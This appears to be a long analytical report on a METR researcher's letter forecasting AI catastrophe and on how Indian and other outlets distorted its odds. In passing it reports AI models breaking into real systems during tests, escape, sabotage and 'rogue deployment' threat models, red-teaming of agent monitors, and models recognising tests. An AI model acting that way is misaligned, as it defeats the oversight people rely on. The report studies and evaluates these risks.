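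METR's closeness to Anthropic matters most when the evidence is secret, as it is here, because outsiders who can't check the reasoning have to rely more on the evaluator's reputation. In the TechCrunch report that EconoTimes drew on, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this test. Breitbart's suspicion would have been more useful if directed at the redactions.

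In mid-November, OpenAI followed with an announcement of similar agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR therefore also has a formal role at Anthropic's largest rival, on terms no more generous to the public than Anthropic's.

### Does METR go easy on Anthropic?

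METR has often agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the company's judgement that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own. Someone who suspected METR of favouritism could cite this agreement.

METR's later reviews were more critical of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claims about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had let METR read five passages missing from the public version and had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

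Jurkovic was the first author of the most critical of these reviews, which appeared on 20 October. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

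Jurkovic and his colleagues did this review under older, stricter terms than those of the new access Anthropic had announced five days earlier. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments before publication but changed none of its conclusions.

Even an unused veto can distort the record if evaluators soften their drafts to avoid it. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since "far from adequate" is harsh language for a softened review.

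In November METR again agreed that the risk had been low but again found fault with Anthropic's report. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold the company had set itself. METR had also compared the public report with a private one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". One of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It could make this small correction only because it had seen the private figures.

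METR's involvement also helped to expose an incident that Anthropic had missed. In July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a further set. Anthropic's staff found that set in August while collecting material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic might not have found the break-in so soon if it hadn't had to prepare material for outside readers.

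METR has red-teamed both Anthropic and OpenAI, deliberately attacking their systems to find weaknesses. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring systems and found a number of vulnerabilities. The results don't suggest that METR looked harder at one company than at the other.

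METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies could decide which private evidence METR made public but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR found that AI agents inside the companies, including Anthropic, plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running on their own without people knowing.

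It is harder to decide what would count as favouring Anthropic. If METR reassures the public, a critic can accuse it of protecting the company's business. If METR raises the alarm, a critic who believes in regulatory capture can say that this helps Anthropic too. White's letter gives the second critic some support, since it broadly accepts METR's November findings and goes straight on to Amodei's proposals for regulation. But it is hard to see how Anthropic gains from a review that calls the company's risk report inadequate, because that finding neither reassures customers nor makes the company look like a model for others.

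On the public record, METR does not go easy on Anthropic. The main reservation is that much of the November evidence is secret. If METR's conclusions from it were too kind or too harsh, nobody outside the two organisations could tell.

### What any of this means for Jurkovic's letter

Jurkovic wrote to his family on his own behalf, so METR's ties count against the letter only if they shaped what he believed or chose to say. The beliefs he shares with his colleagues probably did, since he works with people who think that losing control of AI is a serious possibility. This doesn't make him wrong. But Jurkovic, Christiano and worried researchers at Anthropic read much of the same work and know many of the same people, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers who reached similar conclusions separately.

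The overlap in staff and funders adds little beyond this. Money seems an unlikely motive for the warning. METR might gain if governments required companies to hire outside evaluators, and Jurkovic's career might benefit too. But METR had raised its $71 million three months before Thanksgiving, and telling relatives to buy bottled water is not an easy way to attract business.

Breitbart's description of Jurkovic as an employee of an "Anthropic-aligned" group is least apt when it comes to METR's findings. Five weeks before he wrote the letter, a review with him as first author found Anthropic's case for safety inadequate. Nolan's readers would have had a rather different impression of him if they had known about the review.

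The review also helps explain how Jurkovic could call the risk low in October and compare humanity's chances to a coin toss in November. In October he was judging models that existed in July, which he and his colleagues thought were safe mostly because they weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. Anyone who believes that, and also expects AI to become far more capable within a year or two, has good reason to fear later models.

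For the October review, he had read a version of Anthropic's risk report that the public has not seen, so his relatives might still want to ask how much he knew that he couldn't tell them. If private evidence influenced the odds he gave, neither they nor any newspaper could check it.

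## How did Dainik Jagran and Amar Ujala present the letter?

Dainik Jagran, one of India's most widely read Hindi newspapers, covered the letter on the afternoon of Saturday 28 November, two days after Jurkovic posted it. The paper gave him a flattering introduction and treated his fears as news that readers could act on, but left out his odds, his employer and everything he wanted governments to do. Searches found no article on the letter in Amar Ujala, another large Hindi daily. Amar Ujala may still have run one, but its September stories about similar warnings are the only basis for comparison.

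### One researcher becomes several

The headline of Dainik Jagran's *एआई हो रहा बेकाबू* (2026) first states flatly that AI "is getting out of control", then reports that experts have warned of the danger of a crisis in 2027 bigger than corona, as most Hindi speakers call COVID.

The plural "experts" also appears in the summary under the headline, the photo caption and the first of three highlighted points. According to the summary, experts have advised people to keep cash and 14 days of rations and water at home. Jurkovic's name first appears in the second paragraph of the article itself, which attributes the advice to him alone.

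The paper quotes two other experts at the end. Yoshua Bengio, introduced as the father of AI, warns that people are quickly building AI they don't know how to control. Geoffrey Hinton, introduced as a Nobel laureate, expects that AI could be more intelligent than humans in a few years and wants someone to find a way to control it. The article therefore includes three worried experts, but neither Bengio nor Hinton, as quoted, mentions 2027, COVID or stored food. A reader of the headline would think that several specialists had warned about 2027, when only one had.

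The choice of experts also left out a prominent skeptic. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who has argued for years that fears of AI destroying humanity are overblown. Quoting him would have shown readers that people with the same credentials disagree. Dainik Jagran's readers would more likely conclude that Jurkovic speaks for his field, whereas Faisal's report for Paktechstan at least mentioned that he sees higher risks than many of his peers.

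The paper was also inconsistent about how certain the loss of control is. In the headline, it is already happening. In the summary, it is a danger by 2027, but the caption omits the word "danger" and has experts speaking of AI going out of control by 2027. In the body, the paper reports that Jurkovic believes control over AI is slipping. This last version is the fairest, but it appears well below the headline.

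### The bank and the kitchen

Dainik Jagran opens by asking readers to imagine that their bank has stopped working and they can hardly get anything to eat or drink. It says that nobody would want to live like that and that experts are giving advice on how to avoid it. It then gives the advice about rations and cash.

Nolan also opened with stockpiling, but he was reporting what a researcher had told his family. Dainik Jagran addresses readers directly and places them in the emergency before naming anyone who predicted it. Jurkovic did worry that online banking might fail, but the scene of people going hungry seems to be the newspaper's addition, since nothing like it appears in Faisal's account of the letter.

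The advice is defensible as practical journalism, since a reader in Kanpur can withdraw some money and buy rice but can't slow down an American AI company. However, Dainik Jagran promises that the advice will help people avoid such a situation. Two weeks of food makes a banking failure easier to live through but doesn't prevent one. Jurkovic hoped that strict international rules, pressure on political representatives and a move of talented people into AI safety would prevent a disaster. Dainik Jagran mentions none of these measures, and its only other recommendation is that people should be alert from now on. RT's readers could at least find the call for international rules further down the article.

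The article also omits Jurkovic's prediction that most of today's jobs could disappear within ten years, which is odd for a newspaper with so many young readers looking for work. Without that prediction, the article presents AI only as a sudden disaster and leaves out that it could change people's lives even if no disaster happens.

Neither of Jurkovic's two main estimates appears: the 50% chance for 2030, which had a condition attached, and the 5 to 20% chance for the end of 2027. His description of the numbers as personal assessments is also missing. Dainik Jagran had published a similar figure a month earlier, in an article on human extinction. Jagran (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of AI destroying human civilisation within ten years at 33%. Jurkovic's own figure was also available in India, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk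 to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) had appeared early that morning.

Leaving out the coin toss spared readers a frightening number that is easy to misread. But without any numbers, the Hindi verb सकता है ("can" or "could") can mean anything from a remote possibility to a likely event. Dainik Jagran used it both for AI breaking into essential services and for AI overtaking the cleverest human. Readers couldn't tell that Jurkovic thought people would most likely be able to celebrate the holidays as usual at the end of 2027.

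Dainik Jagran quotes Jurkovic's most emotional line in slightly altered form, saying he is not sure "we will be alive" by next Thanksgiving, but leaves out that he had never felt this way at Thanksgiving before. His relatives could tell from the word "first" in the letter that something had changed in the past year. Without it, the paper's readers could think he worries like this every year.

### The Punjabi version

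Punjabi Jagran, a sister paper, published nearly the same article at 4.34 that afternoon, nine minutes after the Hindi one. The Hindi text contains several mistakes, which the Punjabi editor evidently noticed.

Read literally, Dainik Jagran says Jurkovic issued his warning because corona could become a bigger threat than AI in 2027. It also says people with bad intentions use biological weapons to make biological weapons. Neither mistake would mislead an attentive reader for long, because the headline gets the COVID comparison right and the sentence about weapons makes no sense. Punjabi Jagran corrects both, making AI the bigger threat and the tool that bad actors use to make the weapons.

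A third mistake may have obscured part of the letter's meaning. The Hindi sentence about AI overtaking the world's most intelligent person contains the word दिशानिर्देशों, "guidelines", in a grammatical form that needs another word after it, such as "without" or "according to", but that word is missing. Faisal reports that Jurkovic feared self-improving systems would accelerate beyond human control without strict global rules, so the Hindi writer probably meant "without guidelines". If so, "guidelines" is all that remained of Jurkovic's argument for regulation. The Punjabi editor filled the gap with "according to". In the Punjabi article, AI could therefore surpass the cleverest human by developing itself in line with the guidelines, which is nearly the opposite of what Jurkovic feared.

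The Punjabi version identifies the speaker more clearly than the Hindi one. Its headline still refers to experts in the plural, and adds an exclamation mark after the claim that AI is getting out of control. But the summary underneath makes clear that the warning was personal, introducing one Harvard-educated man, his letter to family and friends, and his doubt that he would live until next Thanksgiving. Someone who read only the Hindi headline and summary would learn only that experts recommend storing food.

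### Testing GPT-5

Dainik Jagran introduces Jurkovic as someone who has carried out the safety testing of GPT-5, and in the next section calls him Harvard-educated. It doesn't mention METR. This is understandable, since few readers of a Hindi daily will have heard of METR, while many have used ChatGPT, which once ran on GPT-5. In October the paper introduced Turner by his connection to Google DeepMind, another name its readers were likely to know.

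The description is broadly true, but a reader might wrongly conclude that Jurkovic worked for OpenAI or was in charge of deciding whether GPT-5 was safe. METR evaluated the model from outside the company. OpenAI gave METR access before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, let it read the model's written reasoning, and answered questions about the model's training. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report.

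METR considered three ways in which a model like GPT-5 might contribute to a catastrophe. It might speed up AI research by a factor of ten or more, so that nobody could keep up with the consequences. It might escape, obtain money and computing power, and keep itself running. Or it might deceive researchers and sabotage their work in ways that made later AI systems more dangerous. All of these would take sustained, competent work, so METR relied heavily on its time-horizon measurement. An AI agent that usually fails at a task of several hours is unlikely to run a secret operation for weeks.

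METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeded half the time, at about two hours and 17 minutes, with an uncertainty range of roughly one to four and a half hours. For an 80% success rate, the estimate was only about 25 minutes. The difference matters for the escape scenario because an escaped AI that failed at half its steps would probably not get far.

Such a test could go wrong if the model knew it was taking a test and hid what it could do. METR's evaluators read samples of GPT-5's reasoning and found that it sometimes recognised a test, but they didn't find enough to overturn their results. They concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by any of the three routes.

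Dainik Jagran used a safety evaluation of GPT-5 to establish Jurkovic's authority but never mentions that the result was reassuring. Readers told that GPT-5's safety tester is telling his family to store food may well infer that he saw something terrible in the model, though the paper never claims this.

Jurkovic's contribution to the evaluation is unclear. The Marathi newspaper Daily Kesari (2026) said he had taken part in GPT-5's safety testing. This claim is more modest than Dainik Jagran's, and safer, because METR's evaluations are done by a team. Neither description shows whether he designed tasks, ran the model, read its reasoning or helped to write the conclusions.

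The label was also out of date, since GPT-5 was more than 15 months old by Thanksgiving 2026. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter issued a week before the letter, listed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among OpenAI's new models. At the growth rates in Jurkovic's 2025 post on time horizons, GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes would grow in 15 months to about ten hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 31 hours if it doubled every four. These figures are extrapolations, not measurements of any particular model, but at either rate a verdict on GPT-5 is a poor guide to the systems that worried Jurkovic in November.

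Dainik Jagran cited Jurkovic's safety testing of GPT-5, a credential that fits easily into a sentence. A better one was that he had been first author of METR's critical October review of Anthropic's risk report, which concerned far newer models and required him to judge a company's whole argument for safety.

The label is decent evidence that Jurkovic knows what AI systems can do and how tests of them fail. That lends some support to his forecast that AI could overtake the smartest humans as early as 2027, although people who do the same kind of work still disagree about the date. It lends much less support to the forecast that banks might stop working, and the mention of Harvard adds little to either. Whether banks stop working depends on how well they defend themselves, how quickly engineers restore a damaged network, and whether anybody with the right tools wants to attack. A banking regulator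 might know more about this than an AI evaluator does, but might still know less about the attacker.

### Bigger than corona

The COVID comparison in Dainik Jagran's headline is closer to the letter than the rest of the headline is. Jurkovic warned that 2027 could bring an event "much more disruptive than COVID". Dainik Jagran wrote, in Hindi, that experts warned of the danger of a bigger crisis. The word for danger keeps the uncertainty, the word for crisis doesn't specify deaths, and "bigger" is if anything milder than "much more disruptive". This half of the headline would have been fair if it had said "an expert" instead of "experts".

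Indian readers may still have understood something different from what Jurkovic meant. To a family that lost someone to COVID, "bigger than corona" probably suggests death before closed banks. The pandemic did disrupt daily life in India, where the government put more than 1.3 billion people under lockdown at a few hours' notice in March 2020 and millions of migrant workers left the cities. But many readers will also remember the spring of 2021, when hospitals ran out of oxygen. The World Health Organization later estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India over the pandemic's first two years, nearly ten times the official count. The Indian government disputed that estimate.

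Jurkovic's closest figure for the likelihood of such an event is his 5 to 20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. In Faisal's account the COVID line comes directly after this estimate, so a reader could easily take the range as the odds of a crisis worse than COVID. Faisal doesn't make that connection, and the two events are not the same. A cyberattack in March 2027 might disrupt life more than COVID did and be over well before December. The estimate also covers an AI takeover, which would be much worse than a disrupted year. The range is therefore a rough guide to his level of worry, and he may have put the chance of a COVID-sized disruption somewhat above or below it.

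His forecasts in online comments show how large such a disruption would have to be. He gave a 10% chance to a cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya. It would do around $100 billion of damage, making it by far the most expensive cyberattack in history. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, a loss of more than $2 trillion, so by this crude measure even that attack would fall well short of COVID. But a week without electricity or bank payments might cost less than a year of lockdowns and still be more frightening to live through.

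Some outlets made the comparison much stronger than Dainik Jagran did. In the Gujarati headline of *AI સુરક્ષા સંશોધકની સનસનાટીભરી ચેતવણી*, published on 27 November, Akila News wrote that a disaster bigger than COVID "will come" in 2027. This wording presents a possible disaster as a certain one. If the chance is around 5 to 20%, the most likely outcome is that no such disaster happens, and a calm 2027 would not greatly surprise Jurkovic. A reader who remembers "will come" would take a calm year as proof that he was wrong, and might take the next warning less seriously.

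The advice also changes meaning. Keeping some food and cash at home is sensible if there is a one-in-ten chance of serious disruption, for much the same reason people buy insurance. But two weeks of rations would be a strangely small response for someone certain that something worse than COVID is a few months away.

Other headlines warned of deaths rather than disruption. A day later Akila News warned that AI could cause more deaths than corona in 2027. Punjab Kesari's *AI मचा सकता कोरोना से भी बड़ा कहर* (2026) combined "a bigger havoc than corona" with a fear of lakhs (hundreds of thousands) of deaths. Taken literally, this combination is odd, because a disaster that killed several lakh people would be much less deadly than COVID, which killed about seven million worldwide even by official counts.

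Jurkovic himself mentioned possible mass casualties, and Dainik Jagran's article likewise has him calling large-scale deaths possible. But he had made two separate claims, that an event might be more disruptive than COVID and that some event might kill many people. Combining them gives a third claim, that AI might kill more people than COVID did, which he seems to have thought much less likely. He gave a 1% estimate for one way this could happen, an AI-assisted biological weapon deadlier than COVID. That estimate leaves out the second half of 2027 and every other cause of death, so his overall estimate would be higher. Still, readers who took "bigger than corona" to mean more deaths were probably worrying about something several times less likely than what he had warned his family about.

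### Amar Ujala in September

Amar Ujala had more time to explain an earlier warning. On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, it published an explainer. In the headline, the paper asks whether AI will finish off humanity and why an Anthropic researcher's claim has increased the world's concern. The researcher is presumably Coxon. In the summary, the paper says it will explain what the researcher said, how Anthropic responded, and what leading experts had warned about before.

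The question in that headline, whether AI will wipe out humanity, prompts readers to imagine it whatever the answer, and the statement that the world's concern has increased is as vague as Dainik Jagran's "experts". But the headline clearly attributes the warning to one researcher, and the word "claim" is fair because he was making a prediction. Amar Ujala also included a reply from the company whose work Coxon had criticised, while Dainik Jagran's account of Jurkovic has no reply from anyone.

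Four days later, Amar Ujala published a broader article on the dispute, credited to The New York Times. Its headline is that the threat to humanity has grown, and that AI companies are warning about it while governments are बेफिक्र ("unworried"). In the summary, Amar Ujala reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others want safety measures, that Sam Altman has raised the possibility of slowing development, and that Donald Trump's priority is to keep America's lead over China.

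Like Dainik Jagran's headline, the first part of this one states as fact what the companies and their critics were still arguing about. "Governments" is also too broad, since the summary mentions only Trump's position. But the story identifies a problem that somebody could solve. Readers learn that the makers of a technology are asking for safeguards, that a president has other priorities, and that slowing down is an option. They might reasonably wonder what the Indian government thinks.

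Dainik Jagran reported Jurkovic's advice to his family to stock their cupboards but left out his advice to press their representatives.

The two articles are only partly comparable, because Amar Ujala's was an explainer about a resignation that millions of people had read about, while Dainik Jagran's was a short item by its digital desk on a Saturday afternoon. Amar Ujala might have treated Jurkovic's letter just as briefly. Dainik Jagran had covered a similar warning in more depth in October, when it gave Turner's probability and reported his concerns about the race between companies and the use of AI to monitor other AI. Its brief treatment of Jurkovic and the misplaced words in the Hindi text suggest that the article was written in a hurry.

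## What happened to the letter's odds and caveats as the story spread?

Jurkovic's letter reached readers in at least seven languages within five days. Most outlets repeated the warning about 2027, but fewer included his odds, and they most often left out his odds for 2027.

### From Thursday to Monday

Jurkovic posted the letter on X on Thursday 26 November at 16:55 GMT, shortly before noon in New York, according to the time encoded in the post's ID, which appears in RT's link. By Friday the post had 809,000 views, according to Punjabi Jagran. X counts a view when a logged-in user sees a post, so far fewer people probably read the letter to the end. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September had drawn about thirty times as many views in two days.

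The earliest news article with a known time was in Gujarati. Akila News, a site run from Rajkot in western India, published it at 4.38 p.m. Indian time on Friday, about 18 hours after Jurkovic's post, and followed it with a quite different article at 6.01. RT's Spanish service published its version at 9.03 p.m. Indian time, and the Colombian station Radio Santa Fe reprinted it the same day as *Aterradora carta de especialista de IA a su familia* (2026). Breitbart's article also appeared on Friday.

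On Saturday the story spread through the Indian press. At 6.58 in the morning the English-language Deccan Chronicle ran a story from ANI, an Indian news agency whose articles many outlets reprint. Two Marathi versions followed that afternoon, Pudhari News' *AI SAFETY ALERT* (2026) at 12.44 and Prahaar's report (2026) at 4.02. Dainik Jagran and Punjabi Jagran published reports about half an hour after Prahaar, and Akila News published two articles that evening. The Marathi newspaper Daily Kesari followed on Monday 30 November. Outside India, the Yemeni news site Khabar Agency covered the letter in Arabic, and Faisal covered it in English for Paktechstan.

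The coverage found from these five days includes nothing by Reuters, the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse or the BBC. RT was the largest international news organisation to report the letter. The absence of the others is not very surprising, since Jurkovic posted on a public holiday and readers had already seen several similar warnings that autumn. But a large newsroom might have called him, asked METR for a comment or found a researcher who disagreed. The articles by RT, Khabar Agency, Faisal and Akila News contain no new comment from Jurkovic or METR and no expert reaction to the letter. Akila News twice told readers that experts disagreed about the risk but named none of them.

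### Who copied whom

Apart from the wire story, the only certain case of copying is Radio Santa Fe's use of an RT article. The Colombian outlet credited RT for the text and the AI-generated picture, and repeated the article almost word for word. Its editor removed the line about food and cash under RT's headline. RT's headline had quoted Jurkovic as saying "No sé si llegaremos" ("I don't know if we'll make it"), while its article quoted him as being "not sure". The editor corrected the headline so that both used "not sure". Radio Santa Fe also dropped RT's link to the letter, so its readers could not check the original as easily.

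Because Radio Santa Fe copied the coin-toss sentence whole, the slowdown condition survived. Outlets that rewrote the story had more chances to lose it.

The other routes are inferred from small details, such as the spelling of Jurkovic's surname. In the languages of the former Yugoslavia, the name sounds like "Yurkovich", but someone who knows only the English spelling might write "Jurkovik". Akila News used "Jurkovik" in both Friday articles, "Yurkovich" at 6.32 on Saturday evening and "Jurkovich" at 11.15 that night. One reporter following the story would probably have settled on a spelling, so it is more likely that the site's writers were adapting at least three different texts.

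The "Yurkovich" article in Akila News and Dainik Jagran's report both give "14 days" of supplies where other outlets have two weeks, and both include the same warning from Yoshua Bengio about building AI that people can't control. Daily Kesari also spells the name "Yurkovich" and, like Dainik Jagran, describes him as someone who worked on GPT-5's safety testing. Daily Kesari datelined its story Washington, and Dainik Jagran listed Washington among its keywords, although METR is in Berkeley, California. Indian papers often put Washington on American news, so this clue would mean little by itself.

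Together these details suggest a common source. Akila News includes the 50% estimate for 2030, which Dainik Jagran omits, so its writer must have used another text or the letter itself, even if some details came from Dainik Jagran. No earlier article with all the shared details has turned up. The list of three dangers is weaker evidence, because both writers could have taken it directly from Jurkovic's post.

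Another group of articles probably derives from an English text. Faisal's sentence about personal assessments nearly matches Breitbart's, and the late Saturday article in Akila News draws the same contrast between personal estimates and established findings. Akila's Gujarati article also has AI overtaking people "at the start of 2027", where Faisal has "as early as 2027". A translator could easily misread the English phrase that way.

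ANI's story may belong to the same group. The Deccan Chronicle's keywords for it include "United Nations AI Panel", and Pudhari News's include Geoffrey Hinton. Faisal mentions the UN panel's brief on AI escaping human control and also cites Hinton. Faisal could have worked from ANI, Breitbart or both, or all of them could have used an article that appeared earlier on Friday. But Hinton and the UN are fairly obvious background for any story about AI risk.

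Khabar Agency, which credits its report to unnamed "agencies", says Jurkovic praised the European Union's AI Act as a model. Neither RT nor Faisal reports this, so Khabar Agency must have had another source, or someone added the praise along the way.

### What reached readers

Breitbart and Faisal gave both of Jurkovic's estimates, along with the slowdown condition and the statement that the numbers were his own. So did the first Akila News article, although its headline announced a sensational "explosion" in the world of technology.

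| Outlet | Source label | COVID comparison | 2030 estimate | No-slowdown condition | 2027 estimate | Numbers called personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akila News, Fri 4.38 pm | Well-known AI safety researcher | "May" be worse in headline, "will" be in first paragraph | Up to 50% | Yes | 5–20%, no cause given | Yes |
| Akila News, Fri 6.01 pm | METR technical staff | Bigger disaster "will come" | No figure | Rules, not a slowdown | 5–20% of people without a vacation | Yes |
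| RT and Radio Santa Fe, Fri | AI safety researcher | "Much more disruptive" | Coin toss | Yes | None | No |
| Deccan Chronicle, Sat, headline only | Researcher | None | 50% | No | None | No |
| Pudhari News, Sat, headline and summary | Researcher | None | Asks "what percentage" | Yes | None | No |
| Prahaar, Sat, headline only | Researcher | Bigger crisis, with a question mark | None | No | None | No |
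| Dainik Jagran, Sat | GPT-5 safety tester, Harvard | Danger of a bigger crisis | None | No | None | No |
| Akila News, Sat 6.32 pm | AI researcher | More deaths possible | Up to 50% | Yes | None | No |
| Khabar Agency, Sat | METR researcher | Impact may exceed COVID's | About 50%, "before 2030" | No | None | Yes |
| Faisal, Sat | METR researcher | "Much more disruptive" | Coin toss | Yes | 5–20%, both causes given | Yes |
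| Akila News, Sat 11.15 pm | METR researcher | More severe effects | No figure | Attached to 2027 | None | Yes |
| Daily Kesari, Mon, headline and summary | Took part in GPT-5 safety testing | Bigger crisis "next year" | None | No | None | No |

RT, Khabar Agency and the 6.32 Akila News article all warned of a crisis in 2027, but the only probability they gave was the 50% for 2030. A reader could easily conclude that the 2027 crisis had a 50% chance of happening. The nearest figure Jurkovic gave for 2027 was 5 to 20%, so that estimate would be 2.5 to 10 times too high.

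RT made this confusion more likely by listing massive job losses and even human extinction in its opening sentence as possible consequences of a crisis in 2027. Jurkovic expected most of today's jobs to disappear over ten years, and his 50-50 odds covered the period to the end of 2030. RT quoted the correct date further down, after it had linked the whole list to 2027.

Khabar Agency changed "before the end of 2030" to "before 2030". This cut a year from a forecast that covered just over four, which makes the danger seem much closer.

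Both Akila News articles that gave the 2030 estimate put it at "up to 50%". A coin toss means 50%, but "up to" makes 50% the maximum, so a reader could suppose that he thought the risk was 20%. The wording was one of the few changes that made him sound less worried.

Translators also had trouble with "disempowered", a word that many English speakers would struggle to explain. RT wrote that humanity might "cede control", which makes the loss sound like a decision. Pudhari News asked in its headline for the percentage chance that AI would take away "human rights" by 2030. People who lose many of their rights under a dictatorship can win them back later, but Jurkovic meant that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Pudhari News did keep the condition in its summary, including that the slowdown would have to be deliberate.

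### Fifty per cent without the condition

The Deccan Chronicle ran the headline "AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns". Newspapers often write their own headlines for wire stories, so the wording may not be ANI's. The headline correctly attributes the warning to one researcher. But Jurkovic gave 50% as the risk if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the headline leaves out that condition.

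An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. In 40 of 100 ways the next four years could go, governments or companies slow AI development substantially, and a 10% risk of disaster remains. In the other 60, nobody slows it, and Jurkovic's coin-toss odds apply. Humanity is destroyed or disempowered in 4 of the 40 and 30 of the 60, for a total of 34 out of 100.

If *s* is the chance of a slowdown and *q* is the risk that remains after one, the overall risk is 0.5(1 − *s*) + *qs*. The values used here, *s* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, are invented for illustration, and Jurkovic might disagree with either.

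The same formula can be written as 0.5 − *s*(0.5 − *q*), so the overall risk is exactly 50% only if a slowdown has no chance of happening or would not reduce the danger. Jurkovic can hardly have believed either, because he asked his relatives to press politicians for rules that would slow the race.

Leaving out the condition also makes Jurkovic seem more pessimistic than he was. Someone who put the overall risk at 50% and accepted the same invented values for *s* and *q* would have to put the risk without a slowdown at about 77%, since 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 is roughly 0.5. The Deccan Chronicle's readers could attribute this much bleaker view to him.

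The difference between 34% and 50% matters most to someone deciding what to do. In the example, a guaranteed slowdown would cut the risk from 50% to 10%. The condition makes Jurkovic's estimate an argument for a policy, because readers can't tell from the number alone that anyone could improve the odds.

Faisal kept the condition in his headline by adding three words, "Without a Slowdown". His headline was longer than the Deccan Chronicle's, at 15 words to 10. But he also said the coin toss was about "survival", although people could lose control of their future and still live.

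### The holidays at the end of 2027

Jurkovic's estimate of a 5 to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays was harder to summarise, because it covers severe disruption as well as an AI takeover. A cyberattack that closed banks and shops through December could count even if humans still controlled every AI system.

So the range is not his estimate of an AI takeover in 2027. To use invented numbers again, if he had 10% in mind and thought disruption four times as likely as takeover, the chance of takeover would be 2%. None of the accounts of the letter gives a breakdown, so takeover might make up most of the estimate or very little of it.

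Faisal explained both possibilities in his article, but his summary under the headline mentioned only "major disruption", so a reader who stopped there would have missed the worse outcome. Someone who heard only about the takeover might have wrongly thought Jurkovic gave AI as much as a one in five chance of ruling the world within 13 months.

The first Akila News article left out both causes. It gave a 5 to 20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate festivals and holidays normally by the end of 2027. An American family would understand "the holidays" as the weeks around Christmas. A reader in Gujarat might think first of Diwali, which comes earlier in the autumn, and wonder why AI would disrupt it.

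By 6.01 that evening, the second Akila News article was saying that 5 to 20% of *people* might be without a vacation by the end of 2027. The writer, or an earlier translator, had probably taken "holidays" to mean time off work and then applied the percentage to people instead of to the chance of the event. Jurkovic's warning of an unlikely event that would affect almost everybody had become a report of a fairly ordinary misfortune for a minority, since many people already go without a vacation every year.

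The same Gujarati article also wrongly says that Jurkovic is not sure he will be alive to see the next disaster. He had written that he was not sure his family would all live to see another Thanksgiving.

### A question mark and four Akila articles

Prahaar asked in its headline whether AI would cause a crisis bigger than corona in 2027, then called this a researcher's serious warning. The question mark makes clear that the crisis might not happen, and "researcher" is correctly singular. Daily Kesari ran almost the same headline without the question mark, so it reads as an announcement. But a question mark fits a 5% chance as well as a 50% one, so readers still need a number to know which is closer. Prahaar also began its article by saying that AI had made many tasks easier and faster, an unusually cheerful opening for a story about this letter.

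Akila News took almost every approach in four articles published within 31 hours. Two appeared in its section for national and international news with a New Delhi dateline, and their headlines opened with nearly the same phrase about the biggest and most sensational explosion. The other two appeared under main news with a San Francisco dateline. At least two people or desks probably covered the letter separately, so the changes in tone between articles don't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

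The first article contained the harshest caveat in any of the coverage. Its writer said that the 50% figure was Jurkovic's own estimate and that the letter offered no concrete facts to support it. This criticism is partly fair. Jurkovic had mentioned the hacks of companies that the same article reported a few lines earlier, but nobody could calculate a 50% chance of losing humanity's future from them.

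The second article, in Akila News, said Jurkovic had broken years of silence. This may be true of what he had told his family, but he had been publishing forecasts since at least 2025 and had posted one on LessWrong two weeks earlier. The article included his warning that the 5 to 20% was not a scientific figure, but it also turned the figure into a forecast about vacations, which made the warning more necessary.

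The 6.32 article on Saturday put the possibility of more deaths than corona in its headline. It gave the World Health Organization's count of over 7.1 million COVID deaths and said scientists believed the true toll may have exceeded 20 million. These figures were real, but the article had no estimate for 2027 and didn't tell readers how likely Jurkovic thought a crisis that year was.

Akila News published its last and calmest version at 11.15 that night. The headline referred to discussion of a prediction, and the line underneath mentioned personal estimates and the need for global rules. In the article, Akila News named METR, called for slower development, and explained that Jurkovic's fears and figures were his own assessments, not established scientific findings, but it did not give either of his probabilities.

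## Does framing of this kind change what readers believe?

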